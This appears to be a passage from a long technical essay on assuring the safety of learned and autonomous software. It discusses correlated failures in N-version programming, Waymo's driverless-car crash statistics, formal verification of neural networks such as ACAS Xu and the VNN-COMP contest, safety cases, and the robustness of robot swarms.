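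Knight and Leveson warned that they had studied one small application, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and they did not conclude that voting is useless. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites Hatton's later analysis of the same data, which found that three voting versions were on average five to nine times as reliable as one. Even a ninefold improvement is small compared with the shortfall in testing, which is a factor of thousands.

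In a modern counterpart to the experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the agents wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 21 of them failed the acceptance test. If the programs failed independently, those in Pascal would be expected to have six shared failures, but they had 426. The results in Rust were almost identical, and the Python programs had 424 shared failures when 57 were expected. Neural networks trained on the same recordings have an equally obvious reason to share mistakes.

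Testing for independence is no easier than testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers who tested them for a century would probably see no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

### Where testing is enough

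Many life-critical systems have much looser limits on failure than an airliner. For example, defibrillator software that decides from a heart trace whether to give a shock might be allowed one dangerous error in 1,000 uses. If *p* is the chance of a dangerous error in each use, the chance of *n* uses without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.001, this falls below 5 per cent when *n* is about 3,000. So about 3,000 representative uses without a dangerous error are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the software meets the limit. If one error occurs, about 4,700 uses are enough. The manufacturer can replay that many recorded traces in a day, and the calculation is the same whether a programmer wrote the software or a computer trained it.

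The requirement that the test traces be representative is demanding. Three thousand traces from fifty patients are not 3,000 independent uses, and traces from one hospital may not resemble those recorded on a railway platform. Specialists have to agree on the right answer for each trace. The engineers must also not have used the same traces to train or select the software, for the reason Ofria's self-copying programs illustrated.

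Some small programs can be tested even more thoroughly. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, described a simple test set-up at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 cases per second on each processor core. He noted that 4.61 million tests without a failure give 99 per cent confidence that a program's failure rate is no more than one in a million uses. A 32-core machine could also test all of the roughly 134 million possible inputs to a program that reads three 8-bit numbers and three on-off signals within a day. As with the evolved multiplexer, nobody would need to understand how such a program works once it had passed every test.

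Systems that rarely have to act are also well suited to testing. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, even their one-in-a-billion requirement needs only 1.3 years of testing. They thought this of little use for flight control, which has to respond many times a second. Under British nuclear guidelines, designers could not assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed greater reliability had to add separate safety mechanisms. About 30,000 demands handled without failure would be enough to support the 1-in-10,000 figure for the software.

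### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the 3/*T* calculation to driverless cars. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

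That distance seemed out of reach for a test fleet, but a commercial service has now almost covered it. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares their crashes with what police records suggest human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
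|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes the true rate is uncertain, but even the 95 per cent upper bound is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate. The figures count every such crash, regardless of who caused it. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

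The newest peer-reviewed version, by Kusano and colleagues (2025) in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million of these miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises its results as 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes. The larger totals since then come from Waymo itself, which reported 94 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes after 220 million miles (Waymo, 2026). The totals overlap, so the successive results don't independently confirm one another.

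A fair comparison depends on choosing the right human drivers. Waymo used crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, left out motorways, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Location matters because the human rate of injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo also raised the human figure for crashes with any injury to allow for the estimated 32 per cent not reported to the police.

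The human group includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and people in old cars. The comparison therefore shows that Waymo's cars do better than the current mix of drivers, but not how much better they do than a sober, attentive driver. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo describes as still under peer review, its cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the average vehicle and 90 per cent fewer than recent models.

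Other gaps remain. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, and none of these cities has much snow. Human staff sometimes advise the cars remotely, so the record reflects the performance of both the cars and the staff. Waymo also doesn't class a crash as serious until it obtains the police report, so the latest count of serious crashes could rise. But federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, and outside researchers can download the data and repeat the calculation. The result doesn't apply to other companies' cars, such as the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

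The data are much weaker evidence about deaths. At the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of the 95 per cent threshold. Waymo says that it has too few miles for a statistical test of deaths, and includes them in the "serious injury or death" category instead. It is reasonable to expect that cars with 95 per cent fewer serious crashes also kill fewer people, but this inference from one kind of crash to another would fail if the software had a rare fault that usually killed someone.

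### Adding evidence from before the road test

Engineers know something about a car before it reaches the road, from simulations, track tests and the design itself. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine this knowledge with evidence from miles driven. Ordinary Bayesian analysis requires the assessor to specify a complete distribution of belief over all possible failure rates, and an arbitrary choice can make the result too optimistic. The conservative method needs only a few statements that the assessor can defend. It then uses the distribution that gives the least favourable result among those that fit the statements.

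In a simple case, the assessor is confident to degree *θ* that the death rate is no more than some low value *ε*, and wants to know whether it is below the human rate *h*. The least favourable distribution puts all of *θ* exactly at *ε* and all the remaining doubt just above *h*, where the miles driven are least able to rule it out. After *T* miles without a death, confidence that the rate is no more than *h* is then at least

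*θ* exp(−*εT*) / [*θ* exp(−*εT*) + (1 − *θ*) exp(−*hT*)]

If engineers start out 90 per cent confident that their car's death rate is at most a tenth of that of human drivers, they need about 76 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that it is safer than human drivers. Without any prior belief, they would need 275 million. If they start out only 50 per cent confident, they need about 300 million, so the weaker belief does not reduce the testing required.

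The method therefore helps most when there is good evidence from before the road test, and such evidence is hardest to get for learned software. An engineer who can't say why a network recognises pedestrians will have trouble defending the 90 per cent figure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a later paper on the same approach, acknowledges that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, which makes operating experience even more important.

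Later work also relaxed the assumption that successive miles are independent trials, since a car that misreads a new road layout may misread it again on the next trip. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, added a second unknown, the chance that the next run fails given that the last one did, so that assessors can still make conservative claims.

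### What an update does to the count

All these calculations assume a constant failure rate. If the rate changes over time, the chance of no failures is exp(−∫*λ*(*t*)d*t*), so a test without failures can only bound the average rate during the test, not the rate the next day.

Even unchanged software can violate the assumption when its circumstances change. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run perfectly for about 35,000 hours and then failed on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies for an hour each would not have revealed the fault either. Daniels and Tudor conclude that engineers cannot have confidence in the results of many software reliability models. The leap-day example is weak support for this, because it shows only that a test has to include the relevant conditions, which is equally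 true of a test of brakes. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini responded to practitioners who rejected probabilities for software failures altogether. They argued that uncertainty about software exists whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that probability is the natural way to reason about it.

An update is a more serious problem. Daniels and Tudor hold that any change to the software restarts the count, unless the engineers can justify keeping the earlier data. They can sometimes do this with a hand-written program, by showing that the change affects only one isolated part. This is much harder with a neural network, because retraining shifts all the weights. Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to the damage a bad repair can do, and that the only way to be confident in a repair seems to be another long run without failure.

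Waymo's 271 million miles combine many software releases. The company argues that pooling releases is normal in vehicle safety research and that recent miles dominate the total. Pooled miles are adequate for judging whether the service has prevented injuries so far, but not whether the latest release is safe. Waymo has reported that its cars were covering about four million miles a week. At that rate, a release would have to stay unchanged for about sixteen months to accumulate 275 million miles. Serious injuries can be tested much sooner, because human drivers have a rate of 0.21 per million miles. Showing that a release does no worse would take about 14 million miles without a serious injury, which the fleet would cover in less than four weeks.

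Zhao and colleagues tried to account for software changes by fitting reliability growth models to how often human drivers took over during 51 months of Waymo's public road tests. Such models can follow a trend across many updates, but their predictions depend on the next update continuing that trend.

Adaptive software keeps changing, so testers can't accumulate hours on a fixed version. If a thousand insulin pumps each learn from their wearer, their combined operating hours can still show how well the learning process has worked on average for similar people, but they can't rule out that a particular pump will later learn something dangerous.

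### A fixed limit or a comparison with people

Premise 1 requires a set limit but leaves its source open. The limit can come from a judgement about how much danger is tolerable, as in aviation, or from present practice, in which case a machine is acceptable if it does less harm than the people or equipment it replaces. Littlewood and Strigini gave robotic surgery as an example in 1993. Surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the danger to patients. If an operation kills one patient in 100 with a human surgeon and one in 200 with a robot, more patients will die if hospitals refuse the robot because nobody can show that it fails only once in a billion hours. Medicine accepts drugs on a similar comparison, after clinical trials.

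This weakens the argument against deployment, but only for tasks that people do badly. Where present practice is already very safe, the comparison leads back to an equally strict limit:

| Standard to meet | Clean experience needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| One dangerous error in 1,000 uses | 3,000 uses |
| Human rate of serious-injury crashes in Waymo's cities | 14 million miles |
| American road deaths, as of 2016 | 275 million miles |
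| One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

Premise 3 is false for the first three, although for road deaths, getting enough miles takes a fleet of thousands of cars. The premise is true for the last and will probably remain so.

A comparison with people also misses problems that a fixed limit can cover. An average can improve while one group fares worse, although Waymo's reductions of 93 per cent in pedestrian injury crashes and 86 per cent in cyclist injury crashes show that its passengers have not gained at the expense of people outside the car. A driverless taxi that is safer than the average driver may also be no safer than a careful one, because the average includes drunk drivers.

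Most of the evidence comes from use, but somebody has to permit the use before that evidence exists. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But that assumes someone already knows the cars are slightly safer. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that authorities might set less stringent requirements for some systems when they first enter service. They described this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by claiming more than the tests can prove.

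The remaining difference is that human drivers make their mistakes separately, while all the cars in a fleet run the same software. One bad release can put the same fault into thousands of cars overnight, and no one could have foreseen it from an excellent average over the previous 271 million miles. A sensible standard for a fleet therefore needs both a comparison with human drivers and a limit on how much harm a single faulty release can do before someone stops it.

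## What can be proved about learned software

Where a limit is too strict for testing, as in flight control, engineers have to reason about the design. For some neural networks and some requirements, programs called verifiers can now prove that no input in a stated range, tested or untested, produces a forbidden output. These proofs are an exception to Premise 4 of the argument against deployment, which is that nobody can reason about the design of learned software.

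### Requirements as formulas

A verifier needs the requirement in mathematical form, usually

for every input *x* in *X*, the output *f*(*x*) is in *Y*

where *X* is the range of situations that the requirement covers and *Y* is the set of acceptable outputs. Some requirements fit this form easily. Suppose a network advises a drone how to avoid other aircraft, and its inputs include the distance and direction of the nearest one. "If another aircraft is straight ahead and closer than 500 metres, never advise that the way is clear" then becomes a few inequalities.

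"Recognise every pedestrian" doesn't fit, because *X* would have to contain exactly the images that show a pedestrian. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million numbers, and nobody knows a formula that picks out the combinations showing a pedestrian. If engineers could write that formula, they wouldn't need the network. Instead, they train the network on images that people have labelled, and use these images in place of the requirement.

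The data specify the right answer only for the images they contain. If hardly any of these show a person pushing a bicycle at night, the network may miss such people, and a reviewer who checks it against its written requirements will find nothing wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain that engineers normally show that software meets its specification by understanding how it works in every circumstance, but that they can seldom do this for learned behaviour.

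Engineers can still write partial requirements. The most common is local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular image must not change its label:

for every *x*′ with |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* in every pixel *i*, label(*x*′) = label(*x*)

This avoids defining a pedestrian by starting from an image that a person has already labelled, but it doesn't cover the next image. Other partial requirements use knowledge of the task. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from its sensor readings. The company's engineers can't write a formula for the correct estimate, but they can require the network's estimate to fall within an expected range whenever the readings are within certain ranges.

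### Why covering the code shows little

For hand-written programs, engineers measure how much of the code their tests run. They may check that the tests run every line or take both branches of every decision. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), applies to decisions that combine several conditions. For each condition, it requires two tests between which that condition and the outcome of the decision change while the other conditions stay the same.

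Suppose a pump stops if the hourly total has reached the limit or the wearer's blood sugar is low. Three tests are enough for MC/DC, one with neither condition true and one with each condition true on its own. A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 2ⁿ. Aviation authorities expect MC/DC for the most critical flight software. If no test can show that a condition changes the decision, the programmer has probably made a mistake.

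The program that runs a neural network contains hardly any decisions. It repeatedly multiplies, adds and applies a simple function, most often the rectified linear unit:

relu(*z*) = max(0, *z*)

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A single test image runs every line of the program. Some of the sums will almost certainly be positive and others negative, so the image also exercises both branches of the program's only decision. That decision has only one condition, so the test satisfies MC/DC as well. A safe network and a dangerous one of the same shape run the same code and differ only in their weights, which code coverage does not measure.

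Researchers have therefore proposed counting the network's units, or neurons, instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test has switched on, and stricter versions count ranges of output or combinations of neurons. However, it is easy to construct a network in which full neuron coverage misses a serious fault. Suppose the output should be the distance of *x* from zero, for *x* between −1 and 1, and training has produced

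*y* = relu(*x*) + relu(−*x*) + 10 relu(*x* − 0.2) − 20 relu(*x* − 0.3) + 10 relu(*x* − 0.4)

The first two neurons alone would give the right answer. The other three add a spike between 0.2 and 0.4 and cancel out everywhere else. A test with *x* = 1 switches on four neurons, and a test with *x* = −1 switches on only the remaining one. Both tests give the correct output of 1, and each neuron is on in one test and off in the other. But at *x* = 0.3 the network gives 1.3 instead of 0.3.

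This example is contrived, and trying to raise neuron coverage may still lead testers to try more varied inputs. But a coverage figure is useful only if there is reason to think high coverage makes faults unlikely. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measured claim, such as "we performed MC/DC testing and found no errors", from the useful claim engineers want to draw from it, such as that the program contains no unreachable code. A theory of MC/DC testing connects the two claims. Bloomfield and Rushby think AI needs new theories of this kind, and that the random tests and robustness checks now in use justify very little confidence.

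### A proof by hand

Without the spike, the network is

*y* = relu(*x*) + relu(−*x*)

Suppose the requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1.5 for *x* between −1 and 1. Testing can't prove this, because there is always another value of *x* to try. The simplest method of proof passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, relu(*x*) and relu(−*x*) each lie between 0 and 1. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2, which isn't enough to prove the requirement.

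The bound of 2 is correct but too loose. It allows for both neurons giving 1 at once, which is impossible because one needs *x* = 1 and the other needs *x* = −1. Splitting the problem at *x* = 0 removes the impossible combination:

- If *x* is between 0 and 1, then relu(*x*) = *x* and relu(−*x*) = 0, so *y* is between 0 and 1.
- If *x* is between −1 and 0, then relu(*x*) = 0 and relu(−*x*) = −*x*, so *y* is again between 0 and 1.

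Together the cases cover every allowed input, so *y* never exceeds 1, and the requirement holds.

One split was enough because both neurons switch at the same value of *x*. In a larger network, each neuron usually switches at a different boundary. Splitting on one neuron creates two cases, splitting on a second creates up to four, and splitting on *n* neurons creates up to 2ⁿ. For 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

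*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that proving even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. No known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. But the worst case needn't occur in practice. If the bounds show that a neuron is always on or always off within the range of interest, the proof doesn't have to consider the two cases separately.

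### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues wanted to verify an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than two gigabytes, which might not have fitted on certified aircraft hardware. The developers found that they could replace the table with 45 small neural networks that took up less than three megabytes in total. Each network had 300 neurons and took five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scored five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to weak or strong turns to the left or right.

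Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. That could not rule out a bad piece of advice somewhere between the tested situations.

The Reluplex method avoids splitting for as long as possible. It searches for an input that would violate the requirement, temporarily allowing a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input. Katz and colleagues illustrated it with the two-neuron network from the proof above, asking whether an *x* between 0 and 1 can produce a *y* between 0.5 and 1. The algorithm starts with every value at zero and raises *y* to 0.5, so one neuron has to output 0.5. That neuron's input is still zero, which breaks the relu rule, so the algorithm raises the input to 0.5 as well. This forces *x* to be 0.5 and the other neuron's input to be −0.5. All the equations now hold, and the algorithm has found an answer without splitting.

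On the real networks, Reluplex split on a neuron only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. On eight simple test problems, each with a four-hour limit, the best general-purpose solver solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties that mattered for collision avoidance. Reluplex proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations with the other aircraft directly ahead. Another property limited the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this property for 41 networks, using about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. It also found a violation of a different property after 11 hours.

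This is direct evidence against premise 4 as a general claim. Engineers could prove from the weights that the networks would never give certain dangerous advice, even though nobody could explain the 300 neurons. These networks were unusually favourable cases, though. They had only five inputs, all physical quantities with a clear meaning, so people could write the requirements.

### The 2026 verification contest

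Developers of verifiers have compared their tools in an annual contest since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. A tool can prove the requirement, find an input that violates it, or give up. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the 2025 round had eight teams and 16 regular sets of problems. The 2026 round had 13 tools and 24 regular sets, with 3,373 problems.

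The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 problems correctly. It proved 1,982 requirements and found counterexamples to 1,182. Like the other leading tools, it replaces simple ranges with sloping lines. For *z* between −1 and 1, for instance, relu(*z*) is never more than (*z* + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons of the earlier example gives

*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + (−*x* + 1)/2 = 1

The *x* cancels, which proves the requirement without splitting. The tool calculates bounds like these for many cases in parallel on a graphics processor, and splits only where the bounds remain too loose.

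These are some of its results:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small-image classifier with 200 categories | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

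Tools have improved greatly on the collision-avoidance networks. Three tools, including the winner, solved all 186 problems. The limit was 116 seconds per problem, and the winner solved many of them in about two seconds.

The table also shows that a network's size is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. Vision transformers, which combine information from different parts of an image in a more complicated way, are much harder to bound, even though the ones tested were designed to be shallow and narrow, with only two or three layers. Their designers had also removed the easiest problems. One tool, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200 transformer problems, but no other tool proved more than 123. The claim needs confirmation, because Ladner and colleagues record ten wrong answers by ACT on other problems and this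 set of problems is badly suited to exposing false proofs.

The traffic-sign results weigh against using these networks in a car. The best network labelled 96 per cent of German test signs correctly, but no tool proved robustness for any of the 45 problems, and the winning tool found a harmful change in 36. These networks use coarse arithmetic to save memory and energy, so the result may not apply to other designs.

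Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, but this makes the networks less accurate. On a standard collection of small photographs, a network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range labelled 84 per cent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66 per cent. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent. The remaining images were either misclassified or had no proof of robustness. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems across six such networks.

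### Proving a network together with its vehicle

A network can satisfy a requirement at every moment and still steer a vehicle into danger, because each command changes the next situation. Engineers therefore need to combine the network *u* with a model *g* of how the vehicle moves:

next state = *g*(state, *u*(state))

They can then look for a set *S* of safe states such that the next state from anywhere in *S* is also in *S*. A vehicle that starts in *S* stays safe for ever, because it never leaves *S*. A verifier therefore only has to check a single step from every state in *S*, rather than an endless sequence of steps.

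The contest included 12 problems of this type, in which a second neural network defines the set *S*. The systems had two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. These requirements cover the whole bounded range of states, whereas local robustness covers only small regions around recorded examples.

A related method proves that a vehicle returns to a desired state. Engineers, or a training procedure, find a function *V* that is zero at the desired state and positive elsewhere. They then prove that *V* falls at every step:

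*V*(next state) < *V*(state)

In the 2026 contest, 80 problems concerned a network that controls a simulated drone moving in two dimensions. The drone behaves rather like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. α,β-CROWN and one other tool settled all 80 problems, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. The other tools found a few counterexamples but no proofs.

A third approach calculates every position a vehicle could reach over a limited time, for example to check that a car keeps a safe distance. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, can do this. The calculation usually has to overestimate the set of possible positions slightly at each step, so long predictions can become too vague to prove anything.

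Most of these systems are very small. The drone problems involved 275 parameters and six inputs, and the designers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network to make the proof easier. The proof is about that approximation, so to apply it to a real drone, engineers also have to bound the difference between the approximation and the drone's actual motion when it flies in wind, has a worn propeller or carries a load.

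Cameras make this harder, because the state of the vehicle doesn't determine the image. To verify a network that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway, researchers added a second network that generates a camera image from the aircraft's position and angle, plus two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The verifier could then work with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Several tools settled all 60 of the resulting problems. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may record a puddle or a low sun that the generator never learned to reproduce.

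### What a correct proof can miss

A verifier does not check whether the requirement itself is right. When Reluplex checked whether "clear of conflict" could ever be the worst-rated advice for a distant, slow aircraft, it found violations in 35 networks. The engineers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The violations had revealed that the requirement was wrong. If the networks had satisfied a wrong requirement, the tool would have reported a proof, and nobody would have had the same reason to re-examine it.

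Bloomfield and Rushby consider requirements the main weakness even of conventional systems. They attribute all failures of modern aircraft to inadequate checking of the safety requirements rather than to software that failed to meet them. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor that measures the angle of the wings to the airflow. A proof that the software followed its specification would not have prevented the aircraft's crashes. However, this record comes from hand-written software that engineers had verified slowly and carefully, so it doesn't show that verification would matter little for a neural network.

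Sensor error is a separate problem because the collision-avoidance proofs concern the distance that reaches the network, which may differ from the true distance between the aircraft. If engineers know that the reading is never wrong by more than 50 metres, they can enlarge *X* to include every reading within 50 metres of the true value. But a broken or blocked sensor can produce an error larger than any such margin.

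Proofs about images often cover only very small changes. In one set of contest problems, the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. In another, a cut-down object detector must keep at least one correct box around an object when the pixels change slightly. The verification tool α,β-CROWN proved 66 of these 72 cases. Such proofs don't show what the software will do when a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, because that changes the image by more than they allow.

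The chosen range can also include situations that never occur. One set of problems tests whether networks that help to run a power grid stay close to its physical limits when demand changes. Its designers acknowledge that the changes in demand they use do not exactly follow physical laws. A proof that covers too large a range is still valid, but a counterexample may be a situation that cannot occur.

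Rounding can also make a verifier's results unreliable, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, whereas the onboard computer rounds every result. Katz and colleagues took precautions against rounding errors in Reluplex itself, but could not guarantee that its proofs were free of them. In the 2026 contest, the organisers ran each supposed counterexample through the network and accepted small differences in the output without penalty. On 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, the winner reported 34 proofs, and two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one problem had both a reported proof and a reported counterexample, presumably because rounding decided a result very close to the limit.

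The verifier may also contain bugs. On a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong answers and α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up gave none, although its developers built it in two months, mostly by instructing an AI coding agent. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. An engineer would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

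### Building a safety case

Since no single proof covers a component such as a pedestrian detector, its makers have to combine proofs with tests and other evidence in a safety case. A method from the University of York, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), divides this work into six stages. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument, and engineers may return to an earlier stage if they find problems.

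For a pedestrian detector, the stages would work roughly as follows:

1. **Scope.** The engineers describe the car, its operating conditions and the hazards to which the detector could contribute. The main hazard is that the car doesn't brake for someone in its path.
2. **Requirements.** They turn "the car must brake in time" into requirements for the detector, such as how far away it must detect a person and how accurately it must locate them.
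3. **Data.** They state what the training and test images must include, such as darkness, rain, children and wheelchair users, and check that the collection does include them.
4. **Training.** They justify the type of network and the training procedure, and show that the result meets the requirements on data kept for development.
5. **Verification.** They test the network on separate data that the developers haven't used, and add formal proofs where they can write the requirement.
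6. **Deployment.** They install the detector in the car, test the two together, and check that the assumptions from the earlier stages hold in use.

The specification problem returns in the second stage. The engineers still can't define a pedestrian in pixels, but they can state how often the detector may miss one under listed conditions. The argument then depends on whether the third stage has produced a representative collection, which is a judgement about the world that no verifier can check.

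A safety case can look complete and still contain a bad step, such as assuming that errors are independent. Suppose the detector misses a person in one image out of ten, and the car records ten images before it has to brake. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person in all ten would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But they may be linked, like the failures of separately written programs, because a coat that blends into the background in the first image probably does so in the next nine.

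Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in such arguments. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Bloomfield and Rushby propose writing doubts into the safety case as "defeaters", such as "the misses may not be independent". Before approval, the engineers have to refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The aim is an argument so complete that nobody can think of new information that would change the conclusion.

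That standard is hard for learned software to meet, because one defeater always applies. The network may depend on some feature of the images that nobody has thought of, as the evolved networks depended on the alternation of food and poison. A proof can rule this out within a stated range. Outside that range, engineers can only reduce the doubt by testing under varied conditions.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want assessors to ask how strongly each piece of evidence favours safety over the alternative. Suppose a safe detector would pass a certain test 99 per cent of the time, and an unsafe one would pass it 90 per cent of the time. An assessor who starts out undecided should be only

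0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) = 52 per cent

confident after a pass.

Their paper addresses the safety policies of companies that build general-purpose AI, but several of its criticisms apply equally to a detector in a car. One is that assessors often define the system too narrowly, as the algorithm alone, and leave out the people who use it and the way updates reach it. Bloomfield and Rushby also criticise "guaranteed safe AI", a proposal to combine a formal specification, a model of the world and a verifier, because they count these as only three of the eight steps in conventional safety engineering. The proposal does not explicitly include hazard analysis, requirements checking or the overall safety case, which they consider the hardest steps and the most likely to fail.

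Engineers may still be able to use a component that they cannot verify. If only weak assurance is available for it, the design of the whole system has to compensate, for instance with a simpler runtime monitor that people can verify.

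## Whether self-organisation makes a system more robust

Another way to compensate for components that nobody can fully trust is to use a large number of them. This is the main engineering argument for copying ant colonies and flocks of birds. If each robot in a swarm has a probability *p* of failing during a mission, and the robots fail independently, the probability that at least one of *N* robots keeps working is

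*R* = 1 − *p*ᴺ

A robot that fails on one mission in ten is too unreliable for important work. But if ten such robots fail independently, all ten will fail on only one mission in ten billion. A swarm also has no central controller whose failure could stop every robot at once.

The formula assumes that robots fail independently, but identical robots running the same code are likely to share any software fault. It also assumes that one working robot can do the whole job and that a broken robot doesn't get in the way of the others. These last two assumptions proved false for the swarms researchers have studied most closely.

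### A swarm that surrounds an object

In *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems* (2006), Winfield, Harper and Nembrini asked whether engineers could use swarms where lives depend on them. They noted that power networks, telecommunications and air traffic control rely on hierarchies of command, and thought these systems might already be as large as anyone could verify. If so, much larger systems might have to work without a hierarchy. They knew of no robot swarm in real use at the time, so they analysed one of their own.

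The swarm's task was to find an object and surround it, as robots might one day contain a chemical spill. Each robot regularly broadcasts its own identity and those of its neighbours, the robots within radio range. When it loses contact with one neighbour, it counts how many of the others are still in contact with the lost one. If the count is no higher than a threshold, usually two or three, the robot is probably drifting out of the swarm, so it turns round. Once it regains its connections, it picks a new direction at random. These rules keep the swarm together even though no robot has information about its own position.

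A robot that senses the object raises its threshold to infinity, so it turns back whenever it loses any connection. The robots that sense the object move differently from the rest, and this difference draws the whole swarm towards the object and then around it, although none of the rules is an instruction to surround anything. Winfield and colleagues tested the rules extensively in simulation, for example with 30 robots, and less extensively on real robots in a laboratory.

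They then carried out a failure mode and effect analysis, a standard method in which engineers list the possible faults and work out what each would do to every function of the system. They considered six faults in individual robots and five behaviours of the swarm: staying together, maintaining a radio network, moving towards the object, avoiding obstacles and surrounding the object. That makes 30 pairings:

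| What fails in the robot | Serious | Minor | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Radio | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Sensors for avoiding collisions | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sensor for the object | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Control system | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Everything | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **6** | **9** | **15** |

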